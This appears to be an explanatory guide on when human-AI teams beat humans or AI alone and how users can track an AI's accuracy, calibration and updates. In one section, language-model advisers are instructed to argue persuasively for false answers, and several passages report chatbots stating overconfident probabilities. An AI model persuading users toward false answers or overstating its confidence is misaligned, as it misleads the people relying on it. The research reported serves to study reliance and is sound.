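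*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 on their own showed no overall effect in either direction, which hinted that the losses were shrinking. Newer evidence does not continue that trend. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using an almost entirely new set of studies. In October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The teams' average *g* was +0.53 against the person alone and −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18) against the better of the person and the AI. Without the eight experiments that fitted worst with the rest, the loss shrinks to −0.20, close to the 2024 figure.

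The second result is based on far less data than the first. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, while 451 compared people with and without it. About seven experiments in eight therefore cannot show whether adding a person improved on the AI alone. The researchers who tested the AI alone may also have chosen unusual tasks.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues had named creative work with generative AI as a promising place to look for complementarity. The 2026 average combines creating and deciding, so it does not rule out gains in creative work, but generative AI has not turned the overall loss into a gain. The researchers now single out division of labour. Teams did better, compared with the better of the two working alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This result is tentative and needs testing in future experiments, because they tested many features without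 correcting for the number of tests.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this second analysis. OpenAI models searched for papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked samples of 30 papers at each step. Claude agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers' own checks used equally small samples. Scattered errors of this kind would probably make the averages less precise rather than reverse them. A more serious limit is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers. These take so long to be published that many of the models in them must be well behind those on sale in late 2026.

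### Whether the experiments gave people a fair chance

The people in these experiments may have done badly because they had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined what participants experienced in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants attended a single session, worked through about 30 cases without practice and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 had any condition with outcome feedback.

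Feedback seemed to matter most when participants also saw explanations of the AI's answers. With explanations but no feedback, teams performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (average *g* of −0.31, interval from −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the average was +0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

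Suppose an AI highlights the text that led it to call a review fake. Someone who learns the right answer after each case may notice that the AI is wrong whenever it relies on exclamation marks and start overruling it in those cases. Without feedback, the highlighting just makes all the AI's verdicts, even the wrong ones, look well reasoned.

The evidence for this is thin, however. The gain with both features rests on 24 comparisons from at most ten studies, and its interval includes zero. The evidence is also correlational, because none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may have done better for some other reason, such as easier tasks. The direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues added other features of the studies to their analysis one at a time, but they agree that only an experiment can settle the question.

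Their figures may also understate how much people can learn. Most studies report one average over all cases, which mixes first attempts with those made after practice. Berger and colleagues could follow learning case by case in three studies. Participants came to side with a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Underspecified human decision experiments considered harmful*. As Berger and colleagues summarise it, many experiments, including some in the 2024 meta-analysis, gave participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to work out the right answer. For example, a participant might see a hotel review and an AI's verdict of "fake" without knowing how often the AI is right or how many of the reviews are fake. The participant would then have no way to work out whether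 to follow the AI. A researcher who reports that participants in such an experiment relied on the AI irrationally is blaming them for lacking information the experiment didn't provide.

This is a strong objection to claims about human bias, but it does less to defend the teams' performance, because they still scored below whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. Outside the laboratory, employees who get an AI tool without any record of its accuracy are in much the same position. The results may fairly predict how teams will perform in workplaces that hand out AI in this way, but underestimate how they will perform in workplaces that let people learn.

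### One dataset, two verdicts

Whether a team beats its AI can depend on how researchers test the AI. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, earning ten cents for each correct answer. They answered some alone and others in conversation with a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. One group had to answer each question alone before starting the conversation. During the conversation, these workers corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

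Two later papers based on these data reach opposite conclusions about whether people with GPT-4o outperform GPT-4o alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, find that they do, while Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, find that GPT-4o does better alone.

| | Riedl and Weidmann | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
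| Person alone | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o alone | 71% | 88.4% |
| Person with GPT-4o | about 80% | 85.1% |
| Llama alone | 39% | 78.7% |
| Person with Llama | about 72% | 79.5% |

(The "about" figures add the average gains that Riedl and Weidmann estimate, 24 and 16 points, to the score for people alone.)

People's scores, with or without AI help, differed by only a few points between the two papers. The papers reach different conclusions about whether the team beats the AI because the AI alone scored 71% in one and 88% in the other. A team score of 80% or 85% is higher than the first and lower than the second.

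Chang and colleagues tested the models alone in two main ways. In the letter-only test, the model had to reply with a single letter, which stops it from working through a problem. GPT-4o does badly at maths under this rule, scoring 48% on high-school maths on a public leaderboard that uses it. In the free-text test, the model received the question and the answer options and could reply at any length, as it would to a real user. GPT-4o does well at maths in this test, better than people working with it.

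The 71% is very unlikely to be a free-text score. When Chang and colleagues compared people using GPT-4o with GPT-4o's free-text answers, the people did worse on 57% of the questions and better on only 15%. A letter-only score would fit much better. If the 71% is a letter-only score, Riedl and Weidmann compared people who had the AI's full reasoning with an AI that was not allowed to reason.

The other paper's selection of cases favours the AI. Kong and colleagues kept only cases in which people answered first and the AI then recommended a definite letter. This leaves out conversations in which the AI never gave a clear answer, which helps to explain Llama's score of 79%. In the less selective free-text comparison, people with Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of the questions and worse on 39%, which is also a small difference. In both comparisons, GPT-4o did better without the person,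 while adding a person to Llama made little difference.

The papers also define synergy differently. Riedl and Weidmann define it as a gain that comes from the joint process and that neither party's own contribution explains, so a team can show synergy without outperforming the better of the two. Their main evidence is that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. But if the AI had to reply with a single letter when tested alone, it might have been able to solve some of these questions by writing out the steps.

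Stronger evidence suggests that working with AI is partly a separate skill. People who did better alone also tended to do better with a chatbot, but the correlation was only 0.34 (1 would be a perfect match).

#### Where the points were lost

People scored lower than GPT-4o partly because they overruled it too often. When their first answer differed from its recommendation, they switched to its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time and would have raised the team's score from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule scored 1.4 points lower than people did, probably because people could read Llama's reasoning and see when it was poor.

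Teams also lost accuracy at an earlier step, when people put their questions to the AI. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations about questions that GPT-4o always got right on its own but the worker still got wrong. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the worker had asked a related but different question or left out a number the problem needed. Better judgment about when to trust the AI would not have helped these workers, because they never saw the right answer. The four-way count leaves out this loss if it records the AI's answers to complete, well-worded questions but staff will be typing their own.

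Riedl and Weidmann ran a similar analysis on an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and, unlike in a conversation, could not reply. On average, the teams beat both people alone and the AI alone. But on every question where the AI was wrong, people who had seen its advice did worse than people who had not. And on one of the three tasks, logic questions from a law-school admission test, the teams' advantage over both did not hold up once the analysis treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, so a different set of questions might have reversed it.

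### Two teams that beat both parties

Some teams do achieve complementarity. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people in a classroom manage the stock of a single product in a computer game. In each period, players chose how many units to order. They earned money on each unit sold and paid to store unsold units. Deliveries could arrive late, and for one product some orders never arrived.

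A standard formula suggested how much to order. In some rounds, a language model that had seen the formula's suggestion also proposed an order and explained it in writing. The scores below measure profit, adjusted so that different products can be compared:

| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
| The language model, which saw the formula's suggestion | 0.482 |
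| The language model, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who saw both suggestions | 0.534 |

People who saw both suggestions did about 10% better than the best result without the partnership. The "person alone" could use the formula, so the experiment shows what a person and a language model add to each other when both already have a conventional tool.

Players improved on the language model's orders mainly in three ways. They reacted faster to sudden jumps in demand, and they ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. They also noticed when orders had gone missing, while the model sometimes kept counting the lost goods as stock on its way. The model had enough information to make all of these adjustments itself, and sometimes it did. The team gained because the person and the model had low error overlap, meaning that they made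 different mistakes.

This kind of advantage may not last, since a stronger model might notice every lost order. The result also rests on only three products. Baek and colleagues estimated how much the average player gained over the better of the player's solo score and the model's. The gain was clear for one product, but the estimates for the other two were indistinguishable from zero, and one was slightly negative.

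Baek and colleagues also asked how many players gained from working with the model. Nobody played the same product both with and without it, so they estimated a minimum share by comparing groups. Suppose 70% of people would score below some level if each received the better of their own score and the model's, but only 10% of people working with the model score below it. Then at least 60% must have gained from working with it. This method gives minimum shares of 60%, 36% and 30% for the three products. With only about 20 people in each group, chance tends to push such estimates above zero, so only the first is strong evidence.

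The second success was in writing. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study at a single hospital, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care in intensive care. An estimated 85% of ratings were at least 4 for texts that an AI drafted and a doctor revised, compared with 65% for texts by doctors alone and 53% for texts by the AI alone. This fits both patterns in the 2024 meta-analysis, as the task was creative and the AI was no better than the doctors. But the ratings are opinions about prepared scenarios, and nobody tested whether families understood the texts better.

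### Medicine and the example of chess

Diagnosis looks less promising. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, pooled 52 studies from clinical settings. AI improved clinicians' performance, and junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, but teams rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. On average, they did no better than the AI alone. Cusacovich and colleagues found something similar in the simulated consultations described earlier, where doctors using the diagnostic AI did not perform significantly differently from the AI alone. The study had only 13 doctors, so it could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction.

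*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies up to October 2025, reports that most of them found benefits from teaming, but that they defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes. Many of these benefits may be augmentation only, meaning that the team outperformed the human alone but not the AI alone.

When researchers collect independent answers from people and AI and combine them with a statistical formula, the combination often beats both, an exception to the otherwise disappointing record. Berger and colleagues call this well documented, and the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an example. So people and AI often have something to add to each other, but much of it seems to get lost when a person has to decide, case by case, whose answer to use.

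Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. Two of the four have a financial interest in medical AI, one as head of a company and the other as an investor. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Their prediction nevertheless follows from the break-even condition, unless doctors become much better at choosing when to overrule the AI.

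Chess is the usual precedent. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. By 2017, according to Medical Economics, computers playing alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers. Human help remained valuable for a while after computers became the better players. It lost its value once computers made so few mistakes that a human who changed the computer's move nearly always made the position worse.

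Chess is unusually unfavorable to the human partner, however, because the human and the machine both see the whole board. The human can add only skill, and the machine is now more skilled. Doctors, by contrast, can sometimes add information that the AI lacks.

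## Learning how reliable the AI is, and how reliable you are

To decide whether to accept or overrule an AI's answer, you need to estimate how often the AI is right on this kind of task and how often you are. An organisation with a file of solved cases can get both estimates from the four-way count. Most people who use AI have no such file, so they rely on a general impression of the AI, formed on a mixture of tasks, and a general impression of themselves. Experiments suggest that both impressions can be badly wrong.

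### Keeping a record of the AI's answers

A track record needs one line for each checked answer, giving the date, the AI's name and version, the type of task, how the answer was checked and the result. The type should be narrow enough that success on one item helps predict success on the next. "Legal work" is too broad, while "finding the termination clause in a supplier's contract" is about right.

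It is best to decide in advance which answers to check, such as every tenth one. People who check only the answers that look odd will overestimate the AI's error rate and miss the mistakes that look plausible. A check also has to compare the answer with something independent of the AI, such as a source document or a fresh calculation, so an answer hasn't been checked just because it reads well and nobody has complained about it.

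Suppose a user checks 30 answers and finds no mistakes. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

An AI that is wrong 10% of the time will pass 30 checks in a row about 4% of the time. By convention, statisticians rule out an error rate only if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. An AI with error rate *p* passes *n* checks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 clean checks, the true error rate may therefore still be as high as about 10%, and after 300 it may be as high as 1%.

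The same reasoning gives limits for a record that contains mistakes:

| Mistakes found | Limit after 30 checks | After 100 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 6% | 2% |

These limits are pessimistic, and the true error rate is probably lower. But someone who needs to be confident of fewer than one error in 1,000 would have to make 3,000 checks without finding an error, which few individuals will do. The rest have to rely on larger tests by other people or keep checking.

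Splitting the record by type of task leaves fewer checks for each type. If 60 clean checks are spread evenly over six types, each type has ten, and ten clean checks are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut, which is less exact for small numbers, gives 30%.) Pooling all 60 to get a limit of 5% works only if the AI is about equally reliable on all six types.

### Why success on hard tasks says little about easy ones

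People who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones of the same kind. Someone who can solve differential equations, for example, can nearly always add. Users seem to expect AI to be at least as consistent. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 online workers answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set of 12 questions, the workers estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. The AI systems had been chosen to do about as well as the people in each topic, but workers who never saw the real scores put the AI 3.0 questions above themselves on average, and the other person only 0.8 above. Workers also expected the AI's ability to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. Those who saw the real scores after every set made most of their corrections within four to six sets.

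The best-known demonstration that AI's abilities are uneven is now dated, since it used GPT-4. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 realistic tasks that GPT-4 could handle, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work than those without it. On another task, which GPT-4 got wrong although it looked no harder to a consultant, those with AI were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer. The "jagged frontier" is the irregular line between tasks the AI can handle and tasks it can't.

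According to MIT Sloan, the researchers designed the last task so that GPT-4 would make an error. The 19% therefore measures the damage when people use AI on a task beyond its abilities, not how often they do so in ordinary work. The more lasting finding is that the consultants could not easily tell which tasks were beyond the AI, although they knew this kind of work well.

Newer models are much more capable, but their abilities are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related easy problems. In one problem, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and each could solve at least one problem in every group. But when a model had to solve all four problems in a group four times each,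 the average success rate fell to 85.8%. The paper contrasts such failures with achievements such as a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university students.

The researchers kept only problems that at least one earlier model had failed, so these figures understate how well the models would do on a random selection of easy tasks. The researchers also gave people one problem from each group, and individuals were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models are on a single attempt. The results show that how easy a task looks to a person is a poor guide to where an AI will fail, not that AI is worse than people at easy tasks.

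They also support recording failures by type, which can show a user where the AI tends to fail. If a model failed 3% of attempts purely at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure was about 86%, so the failures cluster on certain problems, and 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception.

AI models fail most of the time on some tasks that people find easy. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on visual puzzles such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved 10.6% of them, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Newer versions of both models have since been released. The six models also tended to solve different puzzles, so a record of where one model succeeds and fails is a poor guide to another.

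### When an update voids the record

The same is true of two versions of one model. A new version may be more accurate overall but still make mistakes that the old one did not. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argued in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update should be compatible with what users have learned from experience, meaning it should not introduce new errors.

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a user has learned which kinds of case account for the other 100. The user checks those, corrects them all and accepts the rest, so the team makes no errors. An update then raises the AI's accuracy from 90% to 93%. Of its 70 errors, 30 are of the familiar kinds and 40 are of kinds that the old version got right. The user catches the 30 but accepts the other 40, so the team's accuracy falls from 100% to 96% even though the AI has improved.

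Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed penalising new errors during training, which lets a developer trade some accuracy for compatibility. Later studies suggest that people who use commercial language models also face incompatible updates, and they cannot retrain the models themselves.

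*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six language model updates on six benchmarks. A new version could have higher average accuracy and still fail some questions that the old one had answered correctly. No single warning sign, including the new model's confidence, identified these questions across all types of task. The number of new errors can also depend on how the user words the request. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that judged whether documents were relevant to a search. When Gemini 3.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, new disagreements with the human judges were 4.8% under one set of instructions and 11.5% under another.

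When a model is updated, it is especially likely to stop meeting requirements that users left unstated. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that performance fell in 22.9% of the cases it tracked across updates, and that large falls were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Between two versions released less than three months apart, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Someone who relied on that format without asking for it would have received it less often, with no warning.

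A user can guard against this by keeping 50 to 100 questions with verified answers and running them again after each update, and also from time to time, because a provider may change a model without changing its name. The 3/*n* rule applies again. If both versions answer the same 100 questions correctly, the new one may still get up to about 3% of the other questions the old one answered correctly wrong. The old version's record is still a reasonable first guess at the new version's reliability, but the count of checks without an error starts again from zero.

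### What people learn with and without feedback

Many users keep no record of an AI's accuracy and expect to learn from experience how good it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do learn this. In each of their four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false.

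The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, a mixed one half the time and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth conversation the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants gave up their answer for the adviser's:

| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
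|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. The last conversation was about a question they had been very unsure about. In that conversation, they relied less on advisers with worse records, but the unhelpful AI still persuaded 61% of them after giving four wrong answers out of four. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students but gave them no feedback, and the AI's record made no difference to how much they relied on it.

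Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, so differences between groups of students could no longer explain the result. This time the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer on the helpful AI's advice, compared with 21% for the unhelpful AI. Without feedback, students were no more likely to follow the helpful AI, with 38% giving up their answer compared with 48% for the unhelpful one. That difference could easily be chance, so it does not show that they preferred the unhelpful AI.

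Some students in Experiment 3 saw a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. Hints persuaded far fewer students, but feedback again helped them distinguish helpful sources from unhelpful ones. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a helpful source and 6% from an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Being able to question the AI made it more persuasive but did not clearly make its reliability easier to judge.

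In Experiment 4, 263 adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. A good record greatly increased their reliance on the AI but barely increased their reliance on human advisers. They also relied more on the AI in the first conversation, before advisers had any record, taking its answer 83% of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Jones and colleagues conclude that people trust AI at first and lose that trust only when they see evidence of mistakes.

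The 67% of students in Experiment 3 who switched to the AI's answer were overrelying on it, because they had been right and the AI was wrong. Feedback protected students from the bad adviser but made them more likely to accept a wrong answer from the good one, since only 38% of those without feedback switched. Four correct answers are very little evidence that an AI is reliable. By the formula above, they are compatible with an error rate of 53%.

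People also did not always act on what they had noticed. Students in Experiment 1 rated the unhelpful AI 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still took its answer. Students in Experiment 2, who had no feedback, correctly reported that the helpful AI made fewer mistakes than the others, but they relied on all the AIs equally.

These advisers argued for false answers because they were instructed to, whereas an ordinary assistant makes mistakes by accident, and accidental mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and they had only five short conversations, which may not reflect how people behave over months of use. Still, because Experiment 3 used random assignment, it is much better evidence that feedback changes reliance than the correlation between feedback and team gains across earlier studies.

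### Judging your own results

People may be no better at judging themselves. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave participants 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. Those in the AI groups had to consult GPT-4o at least once on each problem. Afterwards, everyone estimated how many they had got right. In the second study, the researchers offered extra money for an accurate estimate.

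| Group | Right out of 20 | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Study 2, with AI (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| Study 2, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 |

In Study 2, AI raised people's scores by more than three and a half problems, though GPT-4o alone did slightly better, at 13.65. People with AI overrated themselves by 3.8 problems and people without it by 3.9. The title of Aalto University's summary, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore overstates the effect. Study 1 did suggest that AI increased the bias, but its comparison group came from an earlier study by other researchers. When Fernandes and colleagues ran their own comparison group, the difference disappeared.

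Participants also rated their confidence after each problem, but these ratings were only a weak guide to whether their answers were right. In Study 1, they averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. A right answer had a higher rating than a wrong answer from the same person about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was almost the same for people without AI.

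Participants in the AI groups who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more, and did no better on the problems. The correlation between self-rated understanding and overestimation was about 0.2 in both studies, so it accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people in how much they overestimated. The studies measured understanding by questionnaire, and people who overrate their test scores may also overrate their knowledge of AI. The finding is a reason not to treat familiarity with AI as a sign of good judgment. It is little evidence about training courses, since the researchers did not give one.

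One proposed explanation for poor self-assessment is that fluent AI answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally warns people they may be wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports this explanation from several studies. It may hold in some settings, but it cannot explain Study 2, where people who struggled through the problems unaided misjudged themselves just as much.

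People sometimes underrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test. On average, those who had worked without AI earlier guessed 0.9 of a question too low and those who had used it guessed 0.5 too low, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence was a much worse guide in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, though the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong. The size and even the direction of the error change with the task, so people have to measure their own error rather than apply a standard correction.

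### Scoring your own unaided answers

Results achieved with an AI measure how well you and the AI perform together, so to find out how good you are on your own, you need answers that you gave before seeing the AI's.

1. Pick one type of task and decide in advance which cases to score, for example the first case each morning. Do not pick the ones that look interesting.
2. Before opening the AI, write down your answer and how confident you are, using a few fixed levels such as 60%, 80% and 95%.
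3. Get the AI's answer and record it next to yours, then write down your final answer.
4. When the truth is known, mark all three. If marking takes judgment, ask a colleague to do it without knowing which answer came from whom.
5. After about 50 cases, work out your share of right answers at each level of confidence, and fill in the four-way table.

Here is an invented result:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
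|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 95% | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| All | 50 | 35 | 70% |

This person's average confidence was 78.5%, but they were right 70% of the time, so they overrate themselves by 8.5 percentage points. Their confidence is still informative, because they were right more often when they felt surer. The problem is with the answers they were 95% sure of, where they got three out of 15 wrong. Someone who was truly right 95% of the time would get three or more wrong out of 15 less than once in 25 attempts. Until there is more data, this person should treat "95% sure" as about 80%.

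Fifty cases give only a rough estimate. A person who gets 35 of 50 right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 56% and 81%. That is enough to conclude that an AI with a well-tested accuracy of 95% is better at the task, but not to tell whether the person is better or worse than an AI that is right 75% of the time.

### When the truth comes late or never

All this assumes somebody eventually learns the right answer. Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory this may be the exception. The results of financial or career advice can take years to appear. A failed job application may have little to do with the AI that helped write it. Some historical, personal and political questions are never settled.

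When an outcome won't be known for a while, it helps to write down the prediction now, with a date for reviewing it. The prediction should be one that someone can later mark right or wrong, such as "the client will renew by June" rather than "the client seems happy." In the meantime, old cases with known outcomes can stand in for new ones, as long as the person doesn't remember the outcome and the AI's training data doesn't include it. Private files or recent events are the safest way to keep the outcome out of the training data. It also helps to check whatever can be checked now, such as the arithmetic and the statements about tax law in a ten-year investment plan.

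If outcomes depend on many things besides the advice, you learn almost nothing from a single case, and only the average over many cases is worth recording. Some outcomes are also missing because of the decision itself. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its record covers only the people it approved. It could learn about the rest by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, if it can afford the losses.

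When the correct answers will never be known, the best substitute is usually a panel of experts who judge the answers without knowing which came from the AI. A record based on their opinions measures agreement with experts rather than accuracy. An easier test is to ask the AI the same question twice, in separate conversations and different words. Suppose a user does this with 50 questions and ten get conflicting answers. At least one answer in each conflicting pair must be wrong, so at least ten of the 100 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 10% on these questions. Consistent answers prove much less, because an AI can make the same mistake every time. Agreement between two different AIs is also weak evidence if they tend to go wrong on the same questions.

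Sometimes none of these methods is practical, and the user has no estimate. An AI's good record on questions with checkable answers cannot substitute for one, for the same reason that its success on hard tasks is weak evidence of how it will do on easy ones.

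## Reading the AI's confidence and explanations

A track record shows how often an AI is wrong on a type of task, but not which of its answers are wrong. To judge a particular answer, the user has to look at the answer itself, which can have up to five signals: words such as "probably", a stated probability, agreement with the AI's other answers to the same question, cited sources, and reasoning. A signal helps only if it tends to differ between right and wrong answers.

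### Why calibrated confidence can miss the errors

Suppose three AIs answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 80 right:

| | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| AI B | 96% | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| | 64% | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| AI C | 99% | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| | 90% | 50 | 32 | 18 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated. But A gives every answer the same confidence, so a user with time to check 50 answers must pick them at random and will find about 10 of the 20 errors. With B, the user can check the 50 less confident answers and find 18. C is badly overconfident, but a user who checks the answers to which it gives its lower confidence will find the same 18 errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives constant confidence like A's as the standard example of calibration without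 discrimination, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. B and C both score 0.75, while A scores 0.5.

A user who has a record of an AI's past accuracy can correct for poor calibration, for example by reading C's "90%" as 64%. No correction will make A's confidence useful, because it contains no information about individual answers.

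### Stated probabilities

Chatbots usually overstate their confidence when asked for a probability. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs gave 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence when the evidence they needed was buried. That confidence was about 80% or more in 120 of these answers (72%) and below 50% in only 15. GPT-5.6 Sol, rather like AI A, stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost all its answers. Claude Fable 5's confidence levels varied more.

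An overconfident AI's stated confidence can still be useful for ranking its answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average stated chance of resolving one was 62%, and it resolved about 10% of them. But its AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.71, so a mathematician choosing which conjectures to try first would have done well to follow its ranking and ignore the percentages. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports the same combination for a model called Microsoft-Decision-1, whose stated confidence was off by 33 percentage points on average but whose AUROC was 0.81.

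Models differ widely. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored each answer by

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and admits to being 25% sure will average 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, about level with a single human volunteer who had internet access. The paper concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. That is a thin basis for the claim, because the two leaders are tied to three decimal places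 and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The five models at the bottom are better evidence that a fairly accurate AI can have worthless confidence.

Developers can train a model to report its confidence more accurately. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model whose confidence averaged 93% on right answers and 84% on wrong ones, which made it hard for a reader to tell them apart. Among answers the model gave with at least 70% confidence, 24% were right before calibration training and 78% were right afterward.

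On easier material, it may be unknown whether the strongest models are less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. On one of the rheumatology question sets, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each made fewer than five mistakes, too few to calculate an AUROC. A user who accepts nearly everything from such a model is relying on its low error rate rather than its confidence.

### Confidence in words

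Most of the time there is no number, and the user has to judge from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information gets lost this way. They first extracted each model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer and which chatbots do not normally display. Then 122 people read the models' answers with their ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table gives the AUROC for both:

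| Model | Internal confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

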